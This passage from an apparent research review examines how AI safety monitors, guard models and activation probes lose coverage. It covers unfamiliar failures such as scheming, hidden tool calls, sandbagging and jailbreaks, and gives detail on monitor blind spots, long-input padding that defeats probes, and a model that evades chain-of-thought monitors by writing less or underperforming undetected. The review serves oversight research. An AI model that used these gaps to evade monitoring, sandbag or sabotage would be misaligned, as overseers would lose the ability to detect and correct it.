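All five checkpoints also came from a single training run, and a second run might have produced a different pattern. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random seeds because one seed is not representative in reinforcement learning generally.

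Different results in an earlier version of the work are a further reason for caution. In slides for a February 2021 workshop, Terrosi and colleagues reported the monitor's recall, which they defined in the same way as coverage, as 75%, 82%, 75%, 77% and 74% at five stages of training. Recall fell by eight percentage points between stages 2 and 5, but even its lowest value was well above the 57% in the published paper. The paper does not explain the difference, and it is unclear whether both sets of figures describe the same five networks.

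The slides put more weight on a combined score of the monitor's accuracy, which fell from 0.68 to 0.28 over the five stages. Most of that fall came between stages 1 and 2, when recall rose and the false alarm rate stayed at 0.29%. This is probably because a safer controller drives further between crashes, so false alarms have more time to accumulate and outnumber the correct ones. A combined score can therefore fall even if the monitor responds to each situation as well as before.

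The car was also far from roadworthy, since even the best controller would have crashed about every 3.4 km in default traffic. Terrosi and colleagues therefore had many crashes to count, but a mature car's rare failures may be quite different.

Finally, the monitor could not cause an accident under the replay method. In the published results, it raised a false alarm in 0.4% to 1% of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that averages one every 10 to 25 seconds, although several in a row may belong to the same alert. A real car that braked this often might well be hit from behind. The crash rates in the table therefore show how many recorded crashes the monitor could prevent, not how safe a car using it would be in traffic.

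Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the problem can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The fall in coverage supports that conclusion well, but I would put less weight on the size of the fall or on the 18%.

### Later and contrary evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with better-trained controllers or several training runs. Researchers have studied how training affects the monitoring of language models, but those monitors work very differently from a LiDAR program.

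*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier driving study, reported more favourable results. It trained a neural network to plan a car's path by imitating human drivers. A rule-based layer checked each planned path and replaced unsafe ones with the most similar safe path it could find. In simulation, the layer cut collisions by 95%, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles, for a network trained on 300 hours of driving. With the layer, collisions also stayed low when the network had trained on as little as five hours.

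The rule-based layer had an easier job than the LiDAR monitor because it could change the plan before the car followed it, while the LiDAR monitor could only brake at the last moment. But the layer relied on the same perception system as the network, so it was not structurally independent of it. The simulated scenes also came from that system's recorded output. If the system had overlooked a pedestrian, the network and the rules would both have missed the danger, and the simulation would probably not have counted a collision. The study shows that a monitor can remain useful over a wide range of training, but its simulation could not reveal failures caused by shared perception.

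Terrosi and colleagues also ask whether coverage would fall further if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the controller. It might, because penalising the controller for each alert would mainly remove the hazards that the monitor already detects. But coverage could rise if the monitor instead corrected the controller's mistakes during training. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, most of them with a monitor that replaced unsafe commands, and tested them with the monitor on and off. They concluded that such training always risks making an agent dependent on the monitor. A dependent agent would keep producing hazards that the monitor can catch, so coverage might look excellent while the agent remained unsafe. Hamilton and colleagues did not measure coverage, so the question is still open.

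### Should developers retest both after every change?

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers must reassess the controller and monitor together each time the learned component changes. Ferreira and colleagues also recommend evaluating monitors inside the complete system, citing a study in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests of the separate component had missed. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024), Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues go further and propose rebuilding the monitor whenever the model is retrained. Their monitor learns which levels of haze and blur make a particular road-sign classifier unreliable, so a new classifier makes the old training labels out of date.

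The main objection is the amount of driving required, which grows as the system improves. Measuring a coverage of about 60% to within five percentage points takes roughly 370 would-be crashes. The checkpoint 5 controller would produce that many in about 1,300 km of default traffic. A controller that would crash once in 100,000 km would need 37 million km. Simulation makes such distances more feasible, but this helps only if the simulated crashes resemble real ones.

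Some changes may need less testing than others. If an update doesn't change any of the controller's commands, it can't change the coverage of a monitor that sees only the car's surroundings and motion. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) compared how different kinds of update affect monitors that read a model's activations. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new examples, substantially reduced a probe's accuracy in 43% to 54% of cases. Quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, did so in fewer than 4%. Duan recommends retesting after any fine-tuning and spot checks after quantization.

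These percentages do not apply to the driving simulation, where the monitor's rules stayed the same and the hazards changed. Duan kept the test prompts the same and measured how the probes' verdicts changed. A developer who retrains a model and monitors it with a probe may face both problems at once, and rerunning the old test prompts would detect only the change in verdicts.

Evidence from the old version can also reduce the amount of new testing, but less than one might expect. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, consider an old system with a known failure rate *p* and an assessor who has confidence *c* that its replacement is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the most that the assessor can conclude is:

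expected failure rate of the new system ≤ *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*)

The last term is there because a replacement that is worse than the old system could, for all the assessor knows, fail on every demand. If the old system failed once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the limit is about 1.1%, or 11 times the old rate. Failure-free tests of the new system can then lower this limit.

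For a car with a monitor, *c* has to be confidence in the whole car, so it can't be based on tests of the controller alone. The controller was clearly better at checkpoint 5 than at checkpoint 2, but the car with its monitor was probably no safer.

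## Experiments on monitors that read what a model writes and does

Many monitors of language models read what the model writes and does, sometimes including its chain of thought, but not its activations. The LiDAR monitor in the driving simulation didn't read its network's activations either, and its coverage still fell when the network changed. Monitors of language models can also lose coverage when the model commits a kind of unsafe act they were not trained to recognise.

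### Monitors with a known gap in their training

Commercial monitors are hard to test on unfamiliar failures because their developers have already trained them on vast collections of unsafe conversations. If a tester did find a new kind of failure, developers would probably train the next version on it. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own monitors and leaving some failures out of the training data. They call their benchmark MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

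The monitors are guard models, language models fine-tuned on about 85,000 labelled conversations to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. In these conversations, one language model wrote the assistant's answers with a chosen level of harmful intent, and another judged how harmful each answer was.

Each guard raises an alarm above a threshold that only 1% of familiar safe conversations exceed. A developer could set this threshold before release, since it requires no examples of the new failures. These are the results for a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model with nine billion parameters:

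| Kind of failure | What the assistant does | Coverage, guard alone | Coverage, with both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Gives harmful answers like those in the training data | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into harmful behaviour | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user and endorses false beliefs | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request disguised, for example, by a simple cipher | 46.3% | 70.0% |
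| Scheming | Reasons in writing about a hidden malicious goal | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | Secretly takes an action, such as emailing out the user's data | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | Claims that a failed or non-existent tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with security holes | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of the seven unfamiliar kinds | | 31.3% | 39.2% |

The guard was equally separate from the monitored model in every row, yet its coverage ranged from 91% to 0%. It missed all 1,998 examples of insecure code, which is the worst case that the reweighting bound allows for untested kinds.

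The guard did worse on missing tools than an alarm that goes off at random 1% of the time. In one example, a user asks for a music playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Tool calls in the training data always succeeded and were labeled "safe", so the guard had apparently learned to treat tool calls as a sign of safety.

Feng and colleagues used another language model to check samples of the training data for examples of each held-out kind. It flagged matches in at most 4% of conversations for six of the kinds and in 7.8% for controlling behaviour. They attribute most of the matches to errors by the checking model. But the guard caught controlling behaviour more often than any other kind, and overlap with the training data may explain some of that success.

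### Two detectors of unfamiliar input

Feng and colleagues also tried flagging conversations because they were unusual, whether or not the guard considered them unsafe. One detector uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. They trained a model on safe conversations only, then had it predict each new conversation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *n* tokens:

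perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × sum of log *p*ᵢ)

Perplexity averages over the whole text, so a short anomaly hardly affects it. A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. If 10 tokens in 1,000 instead have a probability of one in 100, perplexity rises only to 2.08. Perplexity therefore works better for detecting sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the answer, than for detecting a single false statement about a tool.

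The other detector measures Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, adjusted for the cloud's shape. The points here are the activations in the guard's last layer, taken at the end of each conversation. If *h* is the point for a new conversation, and safe training conversations have mean **μ** and covariance matrix **Σ**, the distance is:

*D*(*h*) = √[(*h* − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (*h* − **μ**)]

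In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. With more dimensions, a deviation counts for less in directions where safe conversations vary a lot. The activations come from the guard, so the detector still doesn't need access to the monitored model's internals.

The final score is the guard's score plus λ times the detector's score. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce coverage of familiar unsafe conversations. With both detectors, the Gemma guard's average coverage rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages are higher than those in the table because they include familiar unsafe conversations.

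Adding detectors can also bring a small guard's coverage up to that of a much larger one. A guard built on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had average coverage of 29.3% alone and 36.7% with both detectors. A Qwen guard with about 20 times as many parameters reached 36.0% without them. The small guard with detectors needs far less computing power, but the larger guard was still better on familiar failures, at 88.6% against 84.2%.

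The benefit is less dependable than these averages suggest. For the largest Gemma guard, adding both detectors raised average coverage only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained this guard with unsuitable settings, however. With a stricter threshold that allowed false alarms on 0.5% of familiar safe conversations, the nine-billion-parameter guard gained less than two percentage points.

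Combining five guards by taking the highest of their scores did not help. Average coverage was 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard, because the five gave very similar scores, much like Gottschalk and colleagues' image networks with shared training data.

### The cost in false alarms

To measure how often harmless but unusual conversations raise a false alarm, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. It flagged 10.9% when combined with the perplexity detector and 98.4% when combined with the Mahalanobis detector. The guard and the Mahalanobis detector together caught only 8.5% of hidden tool calls. The Mahalanobis detector responds to anything unusual in the guard's activations, and the change of language stood out there far more than the hidden tool calls did.

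If 5% of a service's safe conversations were in an unfamiliar language, the false alarm rate with the Mahalanobis detector would rise from about 1% to nearly 6%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data cut its false alarms on Swahili to 7.6% and left average coverage of unsafe conversations unchanged. This fix needs little data, but someone first has to check that the flagged conversations are harmless. A developer who checks carelessly could train the detector to miss a new kind of failure.

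The detectors check one conversation at a time, unlike the methods discussed later, which check whole streams of traffic. They seem worth adding where reviewers can handle the extra alarms. But even with both detectors, the guard missed more than 97% of the unsafe acts in three of the seven unfamiliar kinds, so a miss rate measured on familiar failures still can't be relied on for unfamiliar ones.

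### Broader training and ready-made monitors

Commercial guards may have seen many more kinds of failure than these did. Feng and colleagues tested whether variety helps by adding six of the seven held-out kinds to the training data and testing the guard on the seventh. Coverage rose from 37% to 82% for scheming and from 3% to 41% for hidden tool calls, but reached only 2% for insecure code.

Part of this improvement could come from similarity between kinds, since the two involving tools have much in common. Feng and colleagues also trained separate guards with one extra kind each and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The single broadly trained guard caught much more scheming (82% against 58%) and many more hidden tool calls (41% against 24%), but fewer jailbreaks (61% against 69%). The comparison somewhat favours the separate guards, because six guards that each flag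 1% of safe conversations may together flag up to 6%. Variety in training may therefore help more than these figures imply.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 ready-made language models as monitors, mostly inexpensive ones that a developer could afford to run on all traffic. Their benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses, one misbehaving and one harmless, in three categories:

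- Safety and permission violations, such as harmful answers and insecure code, are usually visible in the response itself.
- Sycophancy and bias cover answers distorted by a cue in the prompt. Yang and colleagues kept only cases where the same model answered correctly without the cue, so an ordinary mistake would not count as misbehaviour.
- Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task. Two experts had to agree on every example.

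Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. Some of this tradeoff probably reflects how readily each model calls something misbehaviour. But many models were worse than another model on both measures, so a developer can sometimes reduce both kinds of error by choosing a different model.

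The wording of the monitors' instructions also shifted the balance between missed violations and false alarms. When Yang and colleagues required the monitors to quote evidence for each accusation, the monitors missed fewer safety violations but raised many more false alarms. Explicit violations offer plenty of text to quote, including text that merely sounds suspicious. The instruction made little difference for sycophancy, where no single sentence may show that a cue influenced the answer.

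Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to test whether training a monitor on misbehaviour that is easy to collect would help it detect subtler kinds. Training on safety violations in code cut its miss rate on such violations from 59% to zero, with false alarms on only 3% of harmless responses. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose to 86%. Training on sycophantic answers to questions reduced misses in almost every category, but mainly because the monitor flagged far more responses overall, with false alarm rates ranging from 64% to 93%.

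Training on all 153,581 examples did not solve the problem either. The monitor became better at detecting safety violations, but it missed 70% of unseen specification gaming, compared with 49% before any fine-tuning. A slightly larger Qwen model showed the same pattern. A developer who tested this monitor only on safety violations would have seen it improve and had no warning that it had become worse at detecting specification gaming.

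Both benchmarks show that a monitor's high score on familiar failures is weak evidence of how well it will catch unfamiliar ones, even when nothing inside the monitored model can directly affect the monitor. They don't show what miss rate a current frontier monitor would have, because the guards were small and the tests used examples that researchers had collected or elicited.

### Measuring how much a model's writing reveals

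A monitor may be able to recognise a kind of unsafe act it has not seen before if the model writes down why it is acting. Whether this works depends on the model as well as the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. The written reasoning need not describe every step of the model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing out that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor that can do that step itself can still follow the work.

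OpenAI's suite contains 13 evaluations of three types. Intervention tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change affected the answer. Process tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. Outcome-property tests check whether the monitor can predict a fact about the result that the testers can reliably establish, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

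The main score is called g-mean². As *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) explains, it is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = coverage × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random can't average above 0.25. Coverage of 80% with 10% false alarms and coverage of 90% with 20% false alarms both give 0.72, so a developer can't work out the miss rate from the score, though it is useful for comparing models.

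Intervention tests need an extra step, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 24 of 30 runs with it. The hint has raised the rate from 20% to 80%, an effect of 60 percentage points. Dividing this by 80% shows that the hint caused at least 75% of the hinted answers, or 18 of the 24. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the monitor's credit:

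credited coverage = min(share of hinted answers flagged / share caused by the hint, 1)

If the monitor flags 12 of the 24 answers, it gets credit for catching 0.50 / 0.75, or 67%, of the answers the hint caused. This assumes that all 12 flags fell on those 18 answers, but nobody knows which ones they are. If six of the flags fell on the other six answers, the monitor caught only a third of the relevant ones. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) combines this figure with two measures of how well the monitor avoids false alarms to produce the full intervention score.

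### Longer reasoning, larger models and more training

In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Models that reasoned longer were easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to reason helped too, especially when it could read the chain of thought.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models whose initial training compute varied by a factor of up to 100. Among equally capable models, a small one that reasoned at length was often easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly, probably because a larger model can do more of the work in its activations. A developer could therefore make its system easier to monitor by deploying the smaller model and paying for the longer reasoning. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one departed noticeably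 from the trend, so the size of this benefit is uncertain.

Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability, which rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then changed little. One apparent exception was a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Monitorability on that test fell late in one of the runs.

Guan and colleagues later traced this fall to a statistical error. The original analysis kept every problem on which the intervention appeared to have a positive effect. With only 30 runs per condition, roughly half of the problems with no real effect can pass that filter by chance. The monitor is then marked down for not detecting sandbagging that never happened.

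Keeping only problems with a large apparent effect creates a different bias, because a problem is more likely to qualify when chance has exaggerated its effect. The code released in April 2026 therefore uses 60% of each problem's runs to decide whether the effect is clearly above zero and the other 40% to calculate the score. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the same two-stage procedure for a newer model.

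With this filter, fewer than 10% of the sandbagging problems qualified from about step 600 onwards, too few for Guan and colleagues to report a score. The filter removed the evidence of a decline, but it didn't show that monitorability had held steady. The model had mostly stopped responding to the incentive to sandbag, so there was almost nothing to detect. The driving study has the same difficulty with safer controllers.

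### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models, which reversed the reassuring trend. The decrease appeared on the standard tests, in which nobody encourages the model to evade monitoring.

Astra is also much better at controlling its written reasoning. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 60.9% of cases when that reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, against 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. Training a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought.

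Astra can also do harder tasks without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can handle this way may have become about ten times longer. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor would read its chain of thought. Some successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, according to Financial Express. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought has no evidence in such cases. Verdict independence doesn't help, because the new model produces more of these records. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, evades such monitors even better in some tests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

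OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may therefore be largely limited to misbehaviour that requires little reasoning. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates that monitoring can fail even when the model needs its written reasoning to reach the answer. The reasoning it needs can still leave out the factor that the monitor is looking for.

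Actions remain visible even when the reasoning is not. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive acts would be obvious from the tool calls alone, and the news site Forkast reports that Astra's actions are easier to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sandbagging is harder to detect because deliberately poor work can look the same as an honest failure. When OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform, Astra could do so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. OpenAI's deployed monitor reads both the reasoning and the actions, so if the reasoning becomes harder to monitor, the monitor's overall coverage may not necessarily fall by as much.

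Lower monitorability also complicates the evidence that Astra behaves better. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could have fewer flags because it misbehaved less or because the monitor missed more. If false alarms were negligible and both models misbehaved equally often, the monitor's catch rate for Astra would have to be less than half its rate for Sol. A gap that large seems unlikely for a monitor that also reads actions, but to rule it out, reviewers would have to check the unflagged tasks for misses.

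## Experiments on probes that read a model's activations

A model that writes down less of its reasoning still has to compute what it will do, and a probe can detect signs of misbehaviour in that computation. Because a probe's verdict depends on the model's activations, it may catch a lie that nobody could recognise from the text, but its verdicts can also change whenever the model does.

### From activations to a verdict

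As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token. Let **x**ⱼ be that list for token *j* at one chosen layer, in a text of *n* tokens. A linear probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and averages them over the text:

*z* = (1/*n*) × sum over *j* of (**w** · **x**ⱼ) + *b*

The estimated probability that the text is unsafe is *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), and the monitor raises an alarm when *p* passes a threshold. To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, store the activations, and adjust **w** and *b* to reduce the average of

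loss = −[ℓ log *p* + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − *p*)]

where ℓ is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. The loss is largest when the probe is confident and wrong. The model itself does not change during this training. It computes its activations anyway, so running the probe adds almost no cost.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A learned list **q** determines how much each token counts, and another list, **v**, gives the token's score:

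*z* = [sum over *j* of exp(**q** · **x**ⱼ) × (**v** · **x**ⱼ)] / [sum over *j* of exp(**q** · **x**ⱼ)] + *b*

The probe can then concentrate on a few telling tokens. Practical versions often add up several such averages, called heads.

Both designs can miss a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose each of the 30 tokens in a harmful request scores 6, every other token scores −1, and *b* is 0. With 20 other tokens, the plain average is 3.2, which gives a 96% probability of harm. In an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9998 and the probability is 27%, the same as if the request were absent. An attention probe might give each harmful token 150 times the weight of an ordinary one. The request would then get over 99% of the total weight in the short input but only 0.5% in the long one. A probe can fit short training inputs without learning a larger ratio.

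One remedy is to average over a short window of tokens, slide the window along the text, and keep the highest result. A window that falls inside the harmful request scores 6 however long the rest of the input is. But a long harmless input has many more windows than a short one, and any of them might score highly by accident.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested these designs on requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processed a user's input. The researchers deliberately left some kinds of input out of the training and validation data:

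| Kind of input | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short, harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attacks spread over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |

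The long harmless inputs were coding requests padded with public code to more than 900,000 tokens on average. For the long attacks, the researchers inserted a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. They excluded long attacks built on requests that appeared in the training data.

They trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on the validation data. That data also determined the alarm threshold. False alarms on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as misses, because real attacks are rare. The table compares five probes with three language models that received the input as text, along with an instruction to detect attacks:

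| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 14% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9% | 1% | 29% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 9% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Probe that keeps the highest-scoring token for each of 20 heads | 10% | 0% | 21% | 82% |
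| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11% | 55% | 27% | 0.2% |

The ordinary attention probe and the rolling-window probe did almost equally well on short attacks, which were the only attacks in the validation data. On long attacks, their miss rates differed by 85 percentage points. A developer who tested only short inputs would not have seen this gap.

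Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations for long texts do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe. The rolling-window probe did nearly as well after training only on short inputs. However, its designers chose its formula knowing that length would be the problem. Neither method helped much with detecting attacks spread over several turns, and the training data contained only 41 such attacks.

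The miss rates also depend on how heavily the developer weighs misses against false alarms. When Kramár and colleagues gave misses a fifth of the weight, the rolling-window probe missed 17% of short attacks and 10% of long ones.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Running the selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. A developer can therefore run the probe on every input and use the language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive. This arrangement, called a cascade, accepts inputs that score below a threshold *t*₀, flags those above a higher threshold *t*₁, and passes the rest to the language model.

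The cascade that used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second check had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs passed on to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The cost saving is much more certain than the reduction in error, which may be partly luck because the error ranges overlap widely and the researchers compared possible thresholds on the test data.

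The cascade's miss rate has two parts:

miss rate = P(score ≤ *t*₀ | attack) + P(*t*₀ < score < *t*₁ and the language model misses | attack)

A better language model can reduce only the second part. If a long input pushes an attack's score below *t*₀, the language model never receives that input. So a probe in a cascade needs testing on unfamiliar inputs as much as a probe that works alone does.

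### Training on text the model did not write

Developers rarely have many examples of a model's own misbehaviour, so they often train probes on text that a person or another model wrote. They feed this text through the monitored model as though it had written it. Researchers call such text off-policy, and they call the monitored model's own text on-policy. Activations may differ between the two because off-policy text can contain words that the model would rarely choose.

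Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested the limits of off-policy training. They assembled 163,016 conversations, half of which contain a statement that the model should be able to recognise as false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. Only two of the nine models they probed had written any of this text, one 3% of it and the other 0.7%. When they included lies that models had produced themselves, they added off-policy examples of the same type so that a probe could not succeed by identifying who had written the text.

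They then applied the probes to the models' own runs as agents in two sets of simulated tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents had secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, the software added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's score after the answer "No" with its score after "Yes". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the agent's actions.

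These small differences in AUROC can accompany larger differences in how much sabotage a monitor flags. With thresholds set so that each monitor falsely flagged 1% of harmless steps, the best probe for the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set these thresholds using the test data, which a developer could not do before deployment.

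The agents also had secret instructions to commit sabotage. These instructions could affect the agents' activations, but the text monitors did not receive them. The instructions alone can't explain the probe's success, because the harmless steps included ones that the same agents took before they began the sabotage. However, an agent that chose sabotage on its own would have no such instructions, and its activations might look different.

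Off-policy training therefore carried over well to planted sabotage. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train matching probes on the agents' own text, so how much off-policy data hurts performance remains unknown. Probes trained on such data may detect a decision late. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained probes on invented reasoning that imitated a model's style and tested them on 35 examples of its real reasoning. The probes gave no information about the model's decision before its reasoning began, and became informative only as the decision unfolded.

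### New subjects and new disturbances

A change of subject matter can do more damage than a change of author. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect three properties, each in four to six kinds of conversation. The table gives the typical AUROC when a probe trained on one kind was tested on the others:

| Property | Generated conversations | Real conversations |
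|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| The reply could injure someone | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| The reply follows the user's instruction | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Within a single kind of generated conversation, probes learned all three properties about equally easily, typically making half of their eventual improvement with the first 7 to 11 examples of that kind. The properties differed in how well training on one kind of conversation carried over to another. Refusing without good reason, contradicting a supplied document and embellishing a text are all failures to follow instructions, but a probe that has learned to detect one of them may be poor at detecting the others.

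Four language models generated the training conversations. The choice of model made almost no difference to a probe's AUROC, but the kind of conversation made a large difference. None of the four was the monitored model, so this comparison covers only off-policy text.

The reweighting bound above assumes that a monitor misses every unsafe act of an untested kind. Given these results, that assumption is probably far too pessimistic for a probe that detects high-stakes situations, but much less so for one that detects ignored instructions. A developer can find out which case applies by leaving out one known kind at a time, though this can't cover kinds that nobody has thought of.

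Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, found a similar loss in a probe trained to recognise the moments before a robot-control model fails. The probe's AUROC was 0.972 when a black rectangle covered part of the camera image, as in training, but 0.689 when they shifted the image instead. Even the 0.972 is too high, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks and starting positions. The probe also gave 3.3 separate warnings per undisturbed run when the threshold was set so that 5% of steps in those runs exceeded it. Some of these warnings may have been correct, since the robot failed 43 of 100 undisturbed runs.

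### What deception probes respond to

A probe can score well on a model's own lies without detecting dishonesty. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested earlier lie and deception probes, including three designs by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They had language models answer factual questions as an ordinary assistant and in a role, such as a flat-earther. The models generated all the answers themselves, and most of the probes reached an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B.

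Every false answer in this test followed an instruction to play a role, however, and every true one followed an ordinary instruction. A probe could therefore succeed by recognising the instruction. To rule this out, the researchers put both answers after the same role instruction. These are the results for the three designs by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues:

| What the probe learned from | Original test | Same role instruction |
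|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Short stories in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The answers "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 |

A value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank true answers as more deceptive than false ones.

Another test separated truth from obedience. A model was told to give the answer to a sum in square brackets, and the probes scored both a correct answer in the wrong kind of brackets and a wrong answer in square brackets. All but one of the earlier probes rated the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. The exception was the probe based on a single question, which had ranked answers backwards in the first test. The other probes had apparently learned to associate dishonesty with disobedience, because an honest answer is usually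 also the one the model is supposed to give.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on examples that included instructions to answer incorrectly, so following instructions no longer meant answering truthfully. The probe scored 0.976 when both answers followed the same role instruction. This result strongly supports choosing training data that separates dishonesty from whatever usually accompanies it. Other misleading associations probably remain. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe passed all three of the researchers' tests for such associations but still scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the same role instruction.

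The role-play results depend on what counts as a lie. The researchers define a lie as any statement that contradicts what the model would say when acting as an ordinary assistant. Under a different definition, a model playing a flat-earther isn't deceiving anyone, and a deception probe shouldn't flag its statements. That objection doesn't apply to the test with brackets.

Probes have also been tested on lies that leave no trace in the text. *Did you lie?* (2026) trained models to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that probes were ineffective on those models, but their own probes did much better on seven of them and an eighth they trained themselves, with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, and the probe could tell the true one from the lie. A monitor with verdict independence can't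 do this. But the model's own probabilities for admitting or denying a lie worked about as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908.

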